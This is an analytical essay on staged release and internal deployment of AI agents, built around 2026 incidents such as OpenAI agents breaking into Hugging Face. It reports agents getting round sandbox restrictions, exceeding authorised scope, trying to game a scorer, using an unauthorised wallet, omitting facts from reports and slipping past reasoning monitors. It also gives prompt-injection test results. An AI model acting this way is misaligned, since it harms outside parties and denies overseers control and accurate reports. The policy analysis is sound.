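In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, posted on 20 July 2026, describes what happened during this internal use.

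In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. It had been told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the contest's rules, which ask entrants to open a pull request, a public proposal to change the code, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The test environment was meant to keep it off GitHub, but within about an hour the model had found a way around the restrictions and opened the request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

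OpenAI closed the request quickly, but some contestants had already read it and started using the method. Six later submissions cite the request, and together they lowered the record from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Opus found the request and built on the method.

People outside OpenAI received a result that the company had told the model to keep inside, from a model that none of them could use. It is hard to call this harm, since the contestants got a good idea. But they still had the idea after the request was closed, and if the model had uploaded confidential data or faulty code instead, strangers could have copied that just as fast.

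The pull request was one of several problems. In another task, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions. When an automatic check blocked it, it worked round the check and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking single actions is not enough for a model that works for days, because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused the internal deployment, then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

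Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity. In one of the missed sessions, the model explored other machines belonging to its user and tried and failed to get into some belonging to other employees. An outside reviewer might have rated that session as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and by 20 July it had observed no serious circumvention for several weeks.

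This was a staged release inside the company. OpenAI gave the model to a small group, watched it, stopped, fixed problems and started again. In one respect this worked better than the staged release of GPT-2, because the weights had never left the company and OpenAI could still withdraw the model. Its weakness was that one of the warnings was an effect on outsiders, which the early stages are supposed to prevent.

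### The Hugging Face break-in

On the day OpenAI published that post, its security staff found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what safeguards a model will need, and it turns some safeguards off to measure the model's full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Customers could already use Sol, but the test version lacked the protections that theirs had. Both kinds of agent left their permitted environment, reached the Internet and searched other organisations' systems for help with their tasks.

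The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 May | During training, an agent uses a stranger's leaked credential to look for a file on Hugging Face |
| 26 May | Agents in other research work write a file to Hugging Face, the first that OpenAI has confirmed on an outside platform; around this time an internal team notices forbidden Internet access |
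| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run; they advise that nobody needs to stop it |
| 4–7 July | Agents' activity knocks out an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the Internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
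| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The break-in lasted about three days, and OpenAI took another week to discover that it was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected its data. The earliest contact with outsiders happened during training, before there was a finished model to test and more than two months before the alert that finally led to the discovery.

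At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also took over someone's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored material in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets. None of the people affected had agreed to be involved. There was also no malicious user, so a release norm based first on who the user is and what the user wants would not have helped.

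Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the company first gave the attack logs to Anthropic's Fable 5 and an older Opus model, but both refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. The attacking models had reduced safeguards because their developer had not released them in that form, while the safeguards on released models hindered Hugging Face's investigation.

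### Why the agents did it, and why OpenAI was slow to notice

Two outside organisations investigated the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

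Many agents had tasks with no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers the scorer would accept, but believed it would also check whether they had got them honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

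METR's evidence on the agents' motives is good, though not complete. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The inquiry also concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. OpenAI is the main source on why it noticed so late.

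OpenAI's explanation is that it did not apply its protections for customers to all of its internal tests. It already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most coding agents used by staff, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring with hindsight from this incident. More warnings would also have helped only if somebody acted on them, and people had already seen warning signs without the monitoring. A team noticed forbidden Internet access in late May, and in June the staff on call traced the suspicious activity to the right test and let it continue.

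The incident also shows that one piece of advice in the release norms, to measure dangerous abilities before release, can create the danger it is meant to prevent. Measuring these abilities accurately means removing safeguards. This is safe enough with a text model, because the dangerous text stays on the developer's servers. With an agent, the test may be the riskiest period of its existence. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. Running the model in the ordinary ChatGPT harness, with its standard instructions, could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. Solaiman's gradient puts a fully closed system at the low-risk end, but during the July tests, the agents closed to outsiders were probably far more dangerous to them than the publicly available ones.

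OpenAI shut down the internal model and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. New rules restrict test environments' network connections and require monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they should pause the work.

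### Nineteen incidents by October

In early September, outsiders reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it as another message board. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. On 16 September, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with the first six reports under it. In one of the six, agents that were supposed to use only files on their own computers put files on public websites so that other agents could read them. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep incidents to itself (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

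Most later incidents were less dramatic than the one involving Hugging Face. OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had unexpectedly used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. The agents read only public information and changed nothing. The research lab Transluce, working independently, found what looked like OpenAI agents attempting a crude hack of a Department of Education website, according to Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its systems.

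By mid-October, OpenAI's list had grown to 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, an internal model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, a model from the Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment, which OpenAI found out about in September. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then treated the money as effectively abandoned.

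These cases make it difficult to treat the Hugging Face incident as a freak accident. They do not establish a rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many training and test runs produced them or how many incidents are missing from the list. CNAS (2026), a US policy institute, cites a warning from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the investigators of the July attack. He says companies face more pressure to report incidents that hurt third parties, so incidents confined to their own systems can remain hidden. The list also covers only one developer, and a shorter list from another company might mean that its agents are safer or just that it searched less.

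### Release rules move indoors

OpenAI had written rules for its own staff's use of GPT-6 Astra by the time it released the model. Its Preparedness Framework required safeguards for internal deployment because Astra was skilled at hacking and could act alone. The system card briefly describes these safeguards, and nearly all of them have a counterpart among the older norms.

| Norm for releasing a model | OpenAI's rule for using Astra internally |
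|---|---|
| Test the model before outsiders get it | Alignment tests that can block staff from using it |
| Release it in stages | A first period of restricted use before Astra becomes more widely available to staff as a coding agent |
| Watch how customers use it | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, with people on call who can stop the work |
| Protect weights that are not for publication | Encryption and tighter control over who can reach the weights |
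| Withdraw access when something goes wrong | A pause for any work that does not meet the rules |

Before a release, developers mostly test what a malicious customer could do with the model. Malicious employees are a much smaller worry, so the main change is that the tests that can block internal use cover what the model might do by itself, such as exceed its authority or get round a security barrier. OpenAI also reversed the usual direction of learning by building the monitoring system for Astra's customers on the one it had first used on its own staff's sessions.

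The rules look sensible, and they would have applied to both of the summer's main cases. Their weakest point is probably timing, because a test before internal use comes after much of the training. In May, agents were using strangers' credentials while still being trained. Until that test, OpenAI depends on isolation and monitoring. It now blocks models from the live Internet during training and evaluation. But the monitors rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes do so undetected by the internal monitors.

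Outsiders also have little chance to check any of this. OpenAI's description of the internal rules gives no pass mark for the blocking tests and no length for the restricted period. Researchers at Cornell and Middlebury could study GPT-2 during the pauses between its release stages, but outsiders can study a model that never leaves the company only if the company invites them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need after an incident: the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI gave METR a good deal of access in August, but it did so voluntarily and set the scope itself.

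### Is this just bad security?

A sceptic could accept all of these facts and still deny that they have anything to do with release. The agents got out through software flaws, so the remedy would be a better-sealed test environment. Similarly, when a virus escapes from a laboratory, investigators examine the seals and air filters, not the rules for launching vaccines.

OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional security incident, and many of its fixes were to networks and credentials. If a developer could fully contain its agents, unreleased agents would again have no effects outside the company, and duties to outsiders could wait until release.

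But many of the incidents involved no breach of anyone's security. OpenAI found no compromise or vulnerability in the agents' visits to the Securities and Exchange Commission's websites, and it did not classify the wiki takeover as a security matter. SiliconANGLE quotes its explanation that "we have treated misalignment largely as a research question", which meant writing about such behaviour in system cards and papers. The Next Web points out that the wiki takeover also fits awkwardly into the EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed, which sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. A company that leaves outside effects to its security team will tend to overlook those that involve no breach.

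Existing security law may not help the victims much, since it was written with human intruders in mind. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*) that the offence is knowingly hacking a website, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

Security teams can also make it harder for agents to get out, but they do not usually decide whether the company should be running tens of thousands of agents, some of them on an exceptionally persistent model, with reduced safeguards and some impossible tasks. That was the decision that mattered in July, and it is much like deciding whether a system is ready to launch. When the tests resumed on 7 July, the leaders responsible for the security response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI has since started to write clearer rules on who can stop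 a run and who must approve its restart. A company would normally settle such rules before a product launch.

Zvi Mowshowitz blames the model more than its surroundings. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz's response to the July post about the long-running model, praises OpenAI for pausing and for publishing the details. But it argues that if a model will get around its instructions whenever that helps it finish a task, catching it more often does not fix the problem. This seems right, and it is a reason to value the blocking tests for Astra above the new network controls. A developer can use those tests to reject a model it shouldn't run, instead of isolating the model better and continuing to run it.

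Complete isolation would also make many agents useless. The model in the speedrun needed Slack to report its results, a coding agent has to install software and read documentation, and a travel agent has to contact airlines. So developers will keep connecting unreleased agents to the outside world, and will have to decide which connections each one gets. Internal deployment is not release, because outsiders cannot use the agent. But the first live connection exposes outsiders to what the agent does, so developers should complete the pre-launch checks in release norms before making that connection.

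## Staged release when the stages are permissions

A developer that has finished its checks and connected an agent to the outside world must still decide how much of it to release at first. Under release norms, the developer should start small and widen the release in steps. With GPT-2, "small" meant fewer parameters. A small release of an agent could mean fewer customers, no access to email, or a rule that the user must watch it work, and these limits protect against different risks.

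### What changes from one stage to the next

When developers moved their models behind APIs, they began staging releases by number of users instead of model size. The first customers got the full model, and later stages added more customers. OpenAI still launches models this way. It gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first, then to paying customers and API developers, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026).

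A developer can restrict more things with an agent than with a model, and can restrict each one separately. A stage in an agent's release is therefore a combination of settings: who has access to the agent, which tools it can use, whether it can spend money or send messages, what information it retains, how long it can work, and how closely someone has to supervise it.

GPT-2's stages had an obvious order, but combinations of settings often don't. An agent that can send email but loses its memory every night is neither an earlier nor a later stage than one with a year's memory and no email. One combination is a later stage than another only if it is at least as permissive on every setting.

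The settings also interact. Suppose an agent reads email from strangers and can see its user's files, but can't send anything. A hidden instruction to leak the files fails because the agent can't send them. If the developer then turns on sending, which looked harmless when tested by itself, the same attack can work. Seven settings with two positions each would give 128 combinations, and no developer is going to pilot more than a handful.

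Developers can reverse permissions, which is one advantage of staging a release by permissions instead of model sizes. The host of an agent can later switch off its memory, for example, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

### From Operator to workspace agents

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that clicked, scrolled and typed in a web browser on a remote computer. The browser was, in effect, its only tool. OpenAI called Operator a research preview and at first offered it only to American subscribers on its expensive Pro plan, so it had few users.

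On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, a feature that writes long reports from web sources, and added a terminal for running code and connections to apps such as Gmail. OpenAI first opened it to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers, with 400 messages a month for Pro users and 40 for the others (*Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025). Large organisations and universities were to follow within weeks, while users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland had to wait. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent's wider range of tools and larger audience made its overall risk higher than Operator's. Expanding both tools and audience at once also makes a staged release harder to learn from, because if incidents become more common, the developer can't easily tell which change caused them.

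To offset the higher risk, OpenAI imposed several limits, described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Watch Mode began when the agent used its visual browser somewhere sensitive, such as the user's email or bank account. For the rest of that task, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. OpenAI also trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. The terminal could download only images and certain datasets, such as official government statistics. OpenAI switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that an attacker could not use a prompt injection to extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. It said it might revisit Watch Mode, the terminal restrictions and the ban on memory.

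OpenAI also published test results that help explain why it wanted these limits. By then, Operator had moved to a newer model, o3, and that version is the fairer comparison.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages, in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Resisted attempts to leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Resisted attempts to make it fetch data and leak it | 67% | 75% |
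| Asked for confirmation when it should have | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

ChatGPT agent did worse than its predecessor on four of these five tests. The results are less alarming than they look, because the prompt injection tests measured the model without the monitors and filters around it, and OpenAI says flaws in the confirmation test made that figure an underestimate. For the most serious actions, the agent asked for confirmation 100.0% of the time before financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. Still, an agent that can be made to fetch and leak data in a third of attempts should probably not have access to years of someone's memories. The limits on ChatGPT agent look like a sensible response to its known weaknesses.

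In April 2026 OpenAI launched workspace agents, which teams build to handle recurring work such as qualifying sales leads or preparing weekly reports. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, they keep information from one session to the next, run on schedules, pick up requests from Slack, and keep working while the user is offline. Teams decide whether an agent needs permission for actions such as sending an email. The new product thus dropped two of the July 2025 limits, the ban on memory and the need for a user's presence, and confirmation now depends partly on how a team configures the agent. It is unclear what happened to the terminal restrictions. Workspace agents can write and run code, but The Decoder does not discuss what that code can reach on the Internet.

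OpenAI launched a separate product without some of ChatGPT agent's limits, rather than lifting them on ChatGPT agent itself. The new product was a research preview for businesses, schools and universities. On the Enterprise and Edu plans, administrators can restrict who creates agents and which tools the agents use, and organisations can monitor agents and pause them. OpenAI had replaced some of the user's supervision with an administrator's. This is reasonable for a company with a competent IT department, but an administrator who reviews logs afterwards doesn't provide the same supervision as a user who watches the agent open a bank account page.

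The evidence behind the change is thin. The Decoder mentions built-in safeguards against prompt injection and describes agents that OpenAI's own sales and accounting staff use, which suggests that the product is useful. But it gives no results to compare with the 67% from the previous summer, so an outsider can't tell whether the models had become much harder to attack, OpenAI expected administrators to catch the problems, or customers simply wanted agents with memory.

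A promise to "revisit" a limit doesn't commit the developer to anything. It would be more useful to state at launch what would justify lifting the limit. For example, memory could stay off until the agent resists 99% of attempts to make it fetch and leak data. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a related suggestion to match each high-risk scenario with the measurements that should decide a release, such as how often the agent breaks a constraint and how often attacks succeed. OpenAI can publish this kind of evidence, as it did for dots that September.

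### Claude for Chrome

OpenAI had given a restricted agent to many subscribers. In August 2025, Anthropic instead gave an agent access to users' own browsers, but limited the release to 1,000 users. The agent, a browser extension called Claude for Chrome, can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on sites where the user is already logged in. Users granted access site by site, and Claude asked before making purchases or taking other high-risk actions. Anthropic also blocked some categories of website, including financial services.

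Anthropic published attack success rates with the announcement. It had run 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without its new defences. In one successful attack, a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. The defences lowered the overall rate to 11.2%. They also lowered the rate from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in form fields that a person can't see.

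These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because the attacks were different and Anthropic's lower rate includes defences that OpenAI's tests left out. A rate of 11.2% means about one attack in nine still worked. That would be poor for a product on general sale, but it was easier to justify in a pilot with 1,000 volunteers, since few criminals would bother to set traps for so small a group.

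The pilot's small size also limits what Anthropic could learn from it. A month without incidents among 1,000 users is good evidence about clumsy mistakes and confusing confirmations, but weak evidence about attacks, because more users attract more attackers. If a developer restricts permissions instead of user numbers, as OpenAI did, the agent faces a realistic number of attackers, but the developer learns little about the permissions it withheld.

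When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, it reported an attack success rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with new safeguards, and warned that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The attacker in these tests adapted its attempts, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one. But Anthropic had a new measurement when it widened access, which is closer to the original idea of staged release than the move from ChatGPT agent to workspace agents was.

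### What a month without incidents proves

Suppose a developer gives an agent to 1,000 people for 30 days, and no agent does anything seriously wrong. The developer wants to offer it to a million people next. Simple arithmetic shows that the pilot is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

The pilot produced 30,000 agent-days. We assume for now that every agent-day has the same probability p of an incident, independent of the other days. The probability of n agent-days without an incident is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. If p were any higher, a pilot of this length would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing without an incident.

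The upper bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For the pilot, 3/n is 3/30,000, or one incident per 10,000 agent-days. A million agents running at that rate would cause 100 incidents a day, or about 36,500 a year. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the pilot's results can't rule out 100 serious incidents a day at full scale.

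The developer would need three million agent-days without an incident to bring the bound down to one incident a day among a million agents. A thousand agents would take more than eight years to produce them, while 100,000 agents would take a month. Large stages therefore provide most of the evidence about rare incidents but also expose the most people to them. OpenAI did not have quite the same problem with GPT-2's staged release, because it was mostly looking for general properties of the model, such as how credible its texts were, which a few hundred ratings can establish.

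The same reasoning applies to tests before launch. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on eight tasks with a high risk of mistakenly sharing sensitive data, and it passed all eight. The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/8), gives a 95% upper bound of 31% on the failure rate.

### Shared flaws and ageing agents

The calculation so far overstates how much the pilot shows, because it treats 30 days of one person's agent as 30 independent trials. An agent that handles a dentist's appointments will meet much the same situations every day, so if it is safe on Monday, it is probably safe on Tuesday. Each later day therefore adds less information than the first.

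In the extreme case, some customers' circumstances make their agents fail every day, and the other customers' agents never fail. The pilot then contains only 1,000 trials, one per customer, and the upper bound on the share of failing agents is 3/1,000. Among a million customers, that allows 3,000 failing agents, each causing an incident a day. This bound is thirty times worse than the earlier one, although the pilot's record is the same.

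Most cases lie in between. A rough correction from survey sampling divides the number of agent-days, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of days per agent and ρ measures how similar an agent's days are to each other, from 0 for independent days to 1 for identical ones. With m = 30 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 30,000 agent-days count as about 7,700 independent ones, and the bound rises from 100 incidents a day to about 390.

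Agents of the same product also share their flaws. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that Microsoft has since patched. A specially written email could cause Copilot to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Whether a pilot reveals this sort of flaw depends on whether anyone discovers the attack during those 30 days, and hardly at all on the number of agents, so the pilot is closer to 30 trials than 30,000. Thirty clean days are compatible with a nearly 10% daily chance that someone finds such an attack, which might then work on all million agents.

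A 30-day pilot also gives the developer no data on agents older than 30 days, which may well behave worse, as dots did in OpenAI's longer chains of tasks. Qi and colleagues list agents that keep changing themselves in a changing environment as an open research problem.

If an agent's daily risk rises in proportion to its age, it is *a* on the first day, 2*a* on the second and 30*a* on the last day of the pilot. Over the month, this adds up to 465*a* for each agent and 465,000*a* for 1,000 agents. A clean pilot puts an upper bound of about 3 on the total for 1,000 agents, so *a* could be as high as 6.5 in a million. At that value, an agent would have a daily risk of 0.24% by its 365th day, and a million agents of that age could cause about 2,350 incidents a day. There is no evidence that risk rises in exactly this way, but a steady rise of this kind would be very hard to notice in a month.

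A developer can get early warning of some problems that agents develop with age by keeping the pilot going after the public launch. If the first 1,000 agents start six months before everyone else's and nobody resets them, they will always be six months older than the rest, and some of these problems should appear in them first. The developer would have to keep watching them closely, though its staff will probably have moved on to the next product by then.

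Pilot results also leave out incidents that nobody notices. If monitoring catches only half of all incidents, the upper bound doubles. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI didn't find out until September about a payment one of its models had made in June.

Finally, a clean record covers only what the agent had permission to do. If it could not send email during the pilot, the pilot doesn't show how safely it would send email, however many agents took part. The developer can instead have the agent draft the emails it would have sent, then have people check them and count the bad ones. Confirmations can serve the same purpose, since each proposed purchase a user rejects is an error that would otherwise have happened. The count will be too low if users approve purchases without reading them, so the developer should also check a sample of the approvals.

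### A gate that closed

Staged release assumes that a developer will stop if the evidence is bad. OpenAI did so on 28 September 2026, when it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

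Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Jain described a trade-off between "staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness" (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*). An agent must persist past the first obstacle to be useful, but one that never gives up may break into something to finish the job.

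After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. The improvement is large, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases. If the test had 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%; if it had 1,000, about 0.3%.

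Both of GPT-6.1 Astra's faults are especially bad for an agent whose release is staged by permissions. Some limits hold whatever the model does, such as when the developer switches off its memory, but others depend on the model recognising what the user authorised and truthfully reporting what it did. If a model exceeds its scope and leaves this out of its report, a stage can seem to have had no violations when it did.

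AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld the model but launched its agents, dots, on the older GPT-6 Astra at its developer conference the next day. It also released GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to its other main model. Launching the agents seems reasonable, since the older model had passed its tests. But an agent developer then has two sequences of stages to manage, one for models and one for permissions, and stopping the first need not stop the second.

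The successor came seven weeks later, in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. It is harder to establish what standard the model had to meet. OpenAI highlights the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the new model had to do about as well as the last released one, rather than reach a fixed score.

On that standard the results were mixed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on that work. This is uncomfortably close to the second fault of the model that OpenAI had withheld. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the new fault was much milder or OpenAI decided that the model's other qualities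 outweighed it.

Similar scores may also mean less than before. The new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at getting past monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if models get better at spotting tests, an unchanged score is a sign that things are getting worse. This argument goes a little further than the evidence, since a model can recognise a test and behave the same way outside it, but it shifts the burden of proof towards the developer.

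Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The successor's release supports this objection better than the withholding of Astra 6.1 does. Withholding a model at least goes against a company's commercial interest, whereas releasing its successor seven weeks later, by a standard only the company knows, serves that interest. On 29 September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that calls for an independent external auditor to assess their internal controls, AsiaOne reports. An auditor could check whether a company had applied its own release threshold if the company had written it down.

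### Does staging help?

OpenAI's argument for releasing in steps has changed since GPT-2. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company wrote that it used to expect powerful AI to arrive in one sudden jump, so it practised by treating weak systems with great caution. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from how people use the current one. OpenAI applied this view when it launched ChatGPT agent, writing that it would keep adjusting how much user oversight the agent needs, to make it more useful while keeping it safe.

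Sceptics doubt that staging adds much when a developer hosts its models. Most new models are only slightly more capable than those already on the market, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. And if a developer tests thoroughly before release, leaves a safety margin and monitors use well, a narrow first stage should reveal few problems that the developer has missed. On this view, staging is mainly valuable as a safeguard when developers do these things badly.

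GPT-6.1 Astra supports the sceptics' view. The company found the model's faults in internal tests before any customer had access, so it did not need any stage of public release to find them.

The sceptics' first premise is weaker for agents, though. A new model may be a small step, but letting an agent work unattended, with a memory and a mailbox, is a large one even if its weights haven't changed. No developer we have seen meets their second premise. OpenAI did not notice its own agents' break-in for a week, and human testers found faults in how dots handled confirmations that the automated tests had missed. Staging is therefore quite valuable at present as a safeguard against imperfect testing.

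Staged release is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to rule out rare disasters. A pilot of 1,000 agents for a month will almost certainly reveal a problem that affects one agent-day in a thousand, because about 30 cases should occur. It will probably miss a problem that affects one agent-day in a million. OpenAI's argument about learning from use therefore applies only to common faults.

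Some researchers would rule out the last stage, full autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risk to people grows with the control they hand over to an agent. They rank agents by autonomy, from a model whose output has no influence on what the program does next to a system that writes and runs its own code without limits set by a person. They conclude that developers should not build agents of the last kind and should keep some human control over the others. An agent's clean record in earlier stages would not change this conclusion, because they object to full autonomy itself.

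Workspace agents and dots fall short of that level because people set their permissions. So the disagreement with OpenAI is more about whether the sequence has an end than about any product on sale. OpenAI has described a process for reducing oversight but has not named a level of oversight that it would always keep. Mitchell and colleagues have named a limit, but a developer could remove most confirmations and keep extending running times for years without reaching it.

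The amount of evidence a pilot can provide suggests a limit on which confirmation steps a developer should remove. If an agent books the wrong hotel, the traveller can often get a refund, so a developer can reasonably drop the confirmation after a large trial without errors and restore it if complaints rise. Other mistakes, such as wiping a hospital's records, are unacceptable even once in a million agent-days. To show that the rate is that low, a developer needs at least three million independent agent-days without such a mistake for each version of the agent, and more as the agents age. Few developers will collect that much evidence before they replace the version they tested, so they should keep the confirmation for such actions however good the agent's record is.

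## Access tiers: who may use an agent and what it may do

A hospital that requires confirmation before an agent deletes records still has to decide whose confirmation counts, perhaps a database engineer's but not a receptionist's. Developers handle such differences with access tiers, which are classes of users who get specific capabilities under specific conditions.

For a model behind an API, a single tier can settle nearly every question about access. The developer decides who may use the model and which requests it will answer, and the answer remains text until the customer acts on it. With an agent, the developer has to ask separately who may use it, what it may do for that person, and whether the owners of the systems it enters agree. For example, an airline may ban agents from its website even if the developer has verified the traveller and the traveller has let a booking agent spend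 up to €500 on a ticket.

### Checking who the user is

Developers have used identity-based tiers mainly to control access to hacking skills, because defenders and criminals make much the same requests. A bank and a thief could both use a model to find flaws in the bank's software, and the wording of a request may not reveal who sent it. In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because the model was so good at hacking. It instead gave selected organisations access to the model for securing software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

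OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber checks the identity of people and firms that do defensive security work, and gives those who pass a model that refuses less of that work. OpenAI's Daybreak programme sorts cyber access into levels, with more permissive model behaviour for users who have been vetted more closely. OpenAI also limited its preview of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, so it did not decide alone who was trustworthy enough for access.

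Toh and Jain would extend this approach to all AI systems. They propose three tiers, named after what people use the systems for.

| Tier | Who gets access | What the provider checks or records | What the tier unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Nothing | Systems with deliberately limited ability, which may be free to download |
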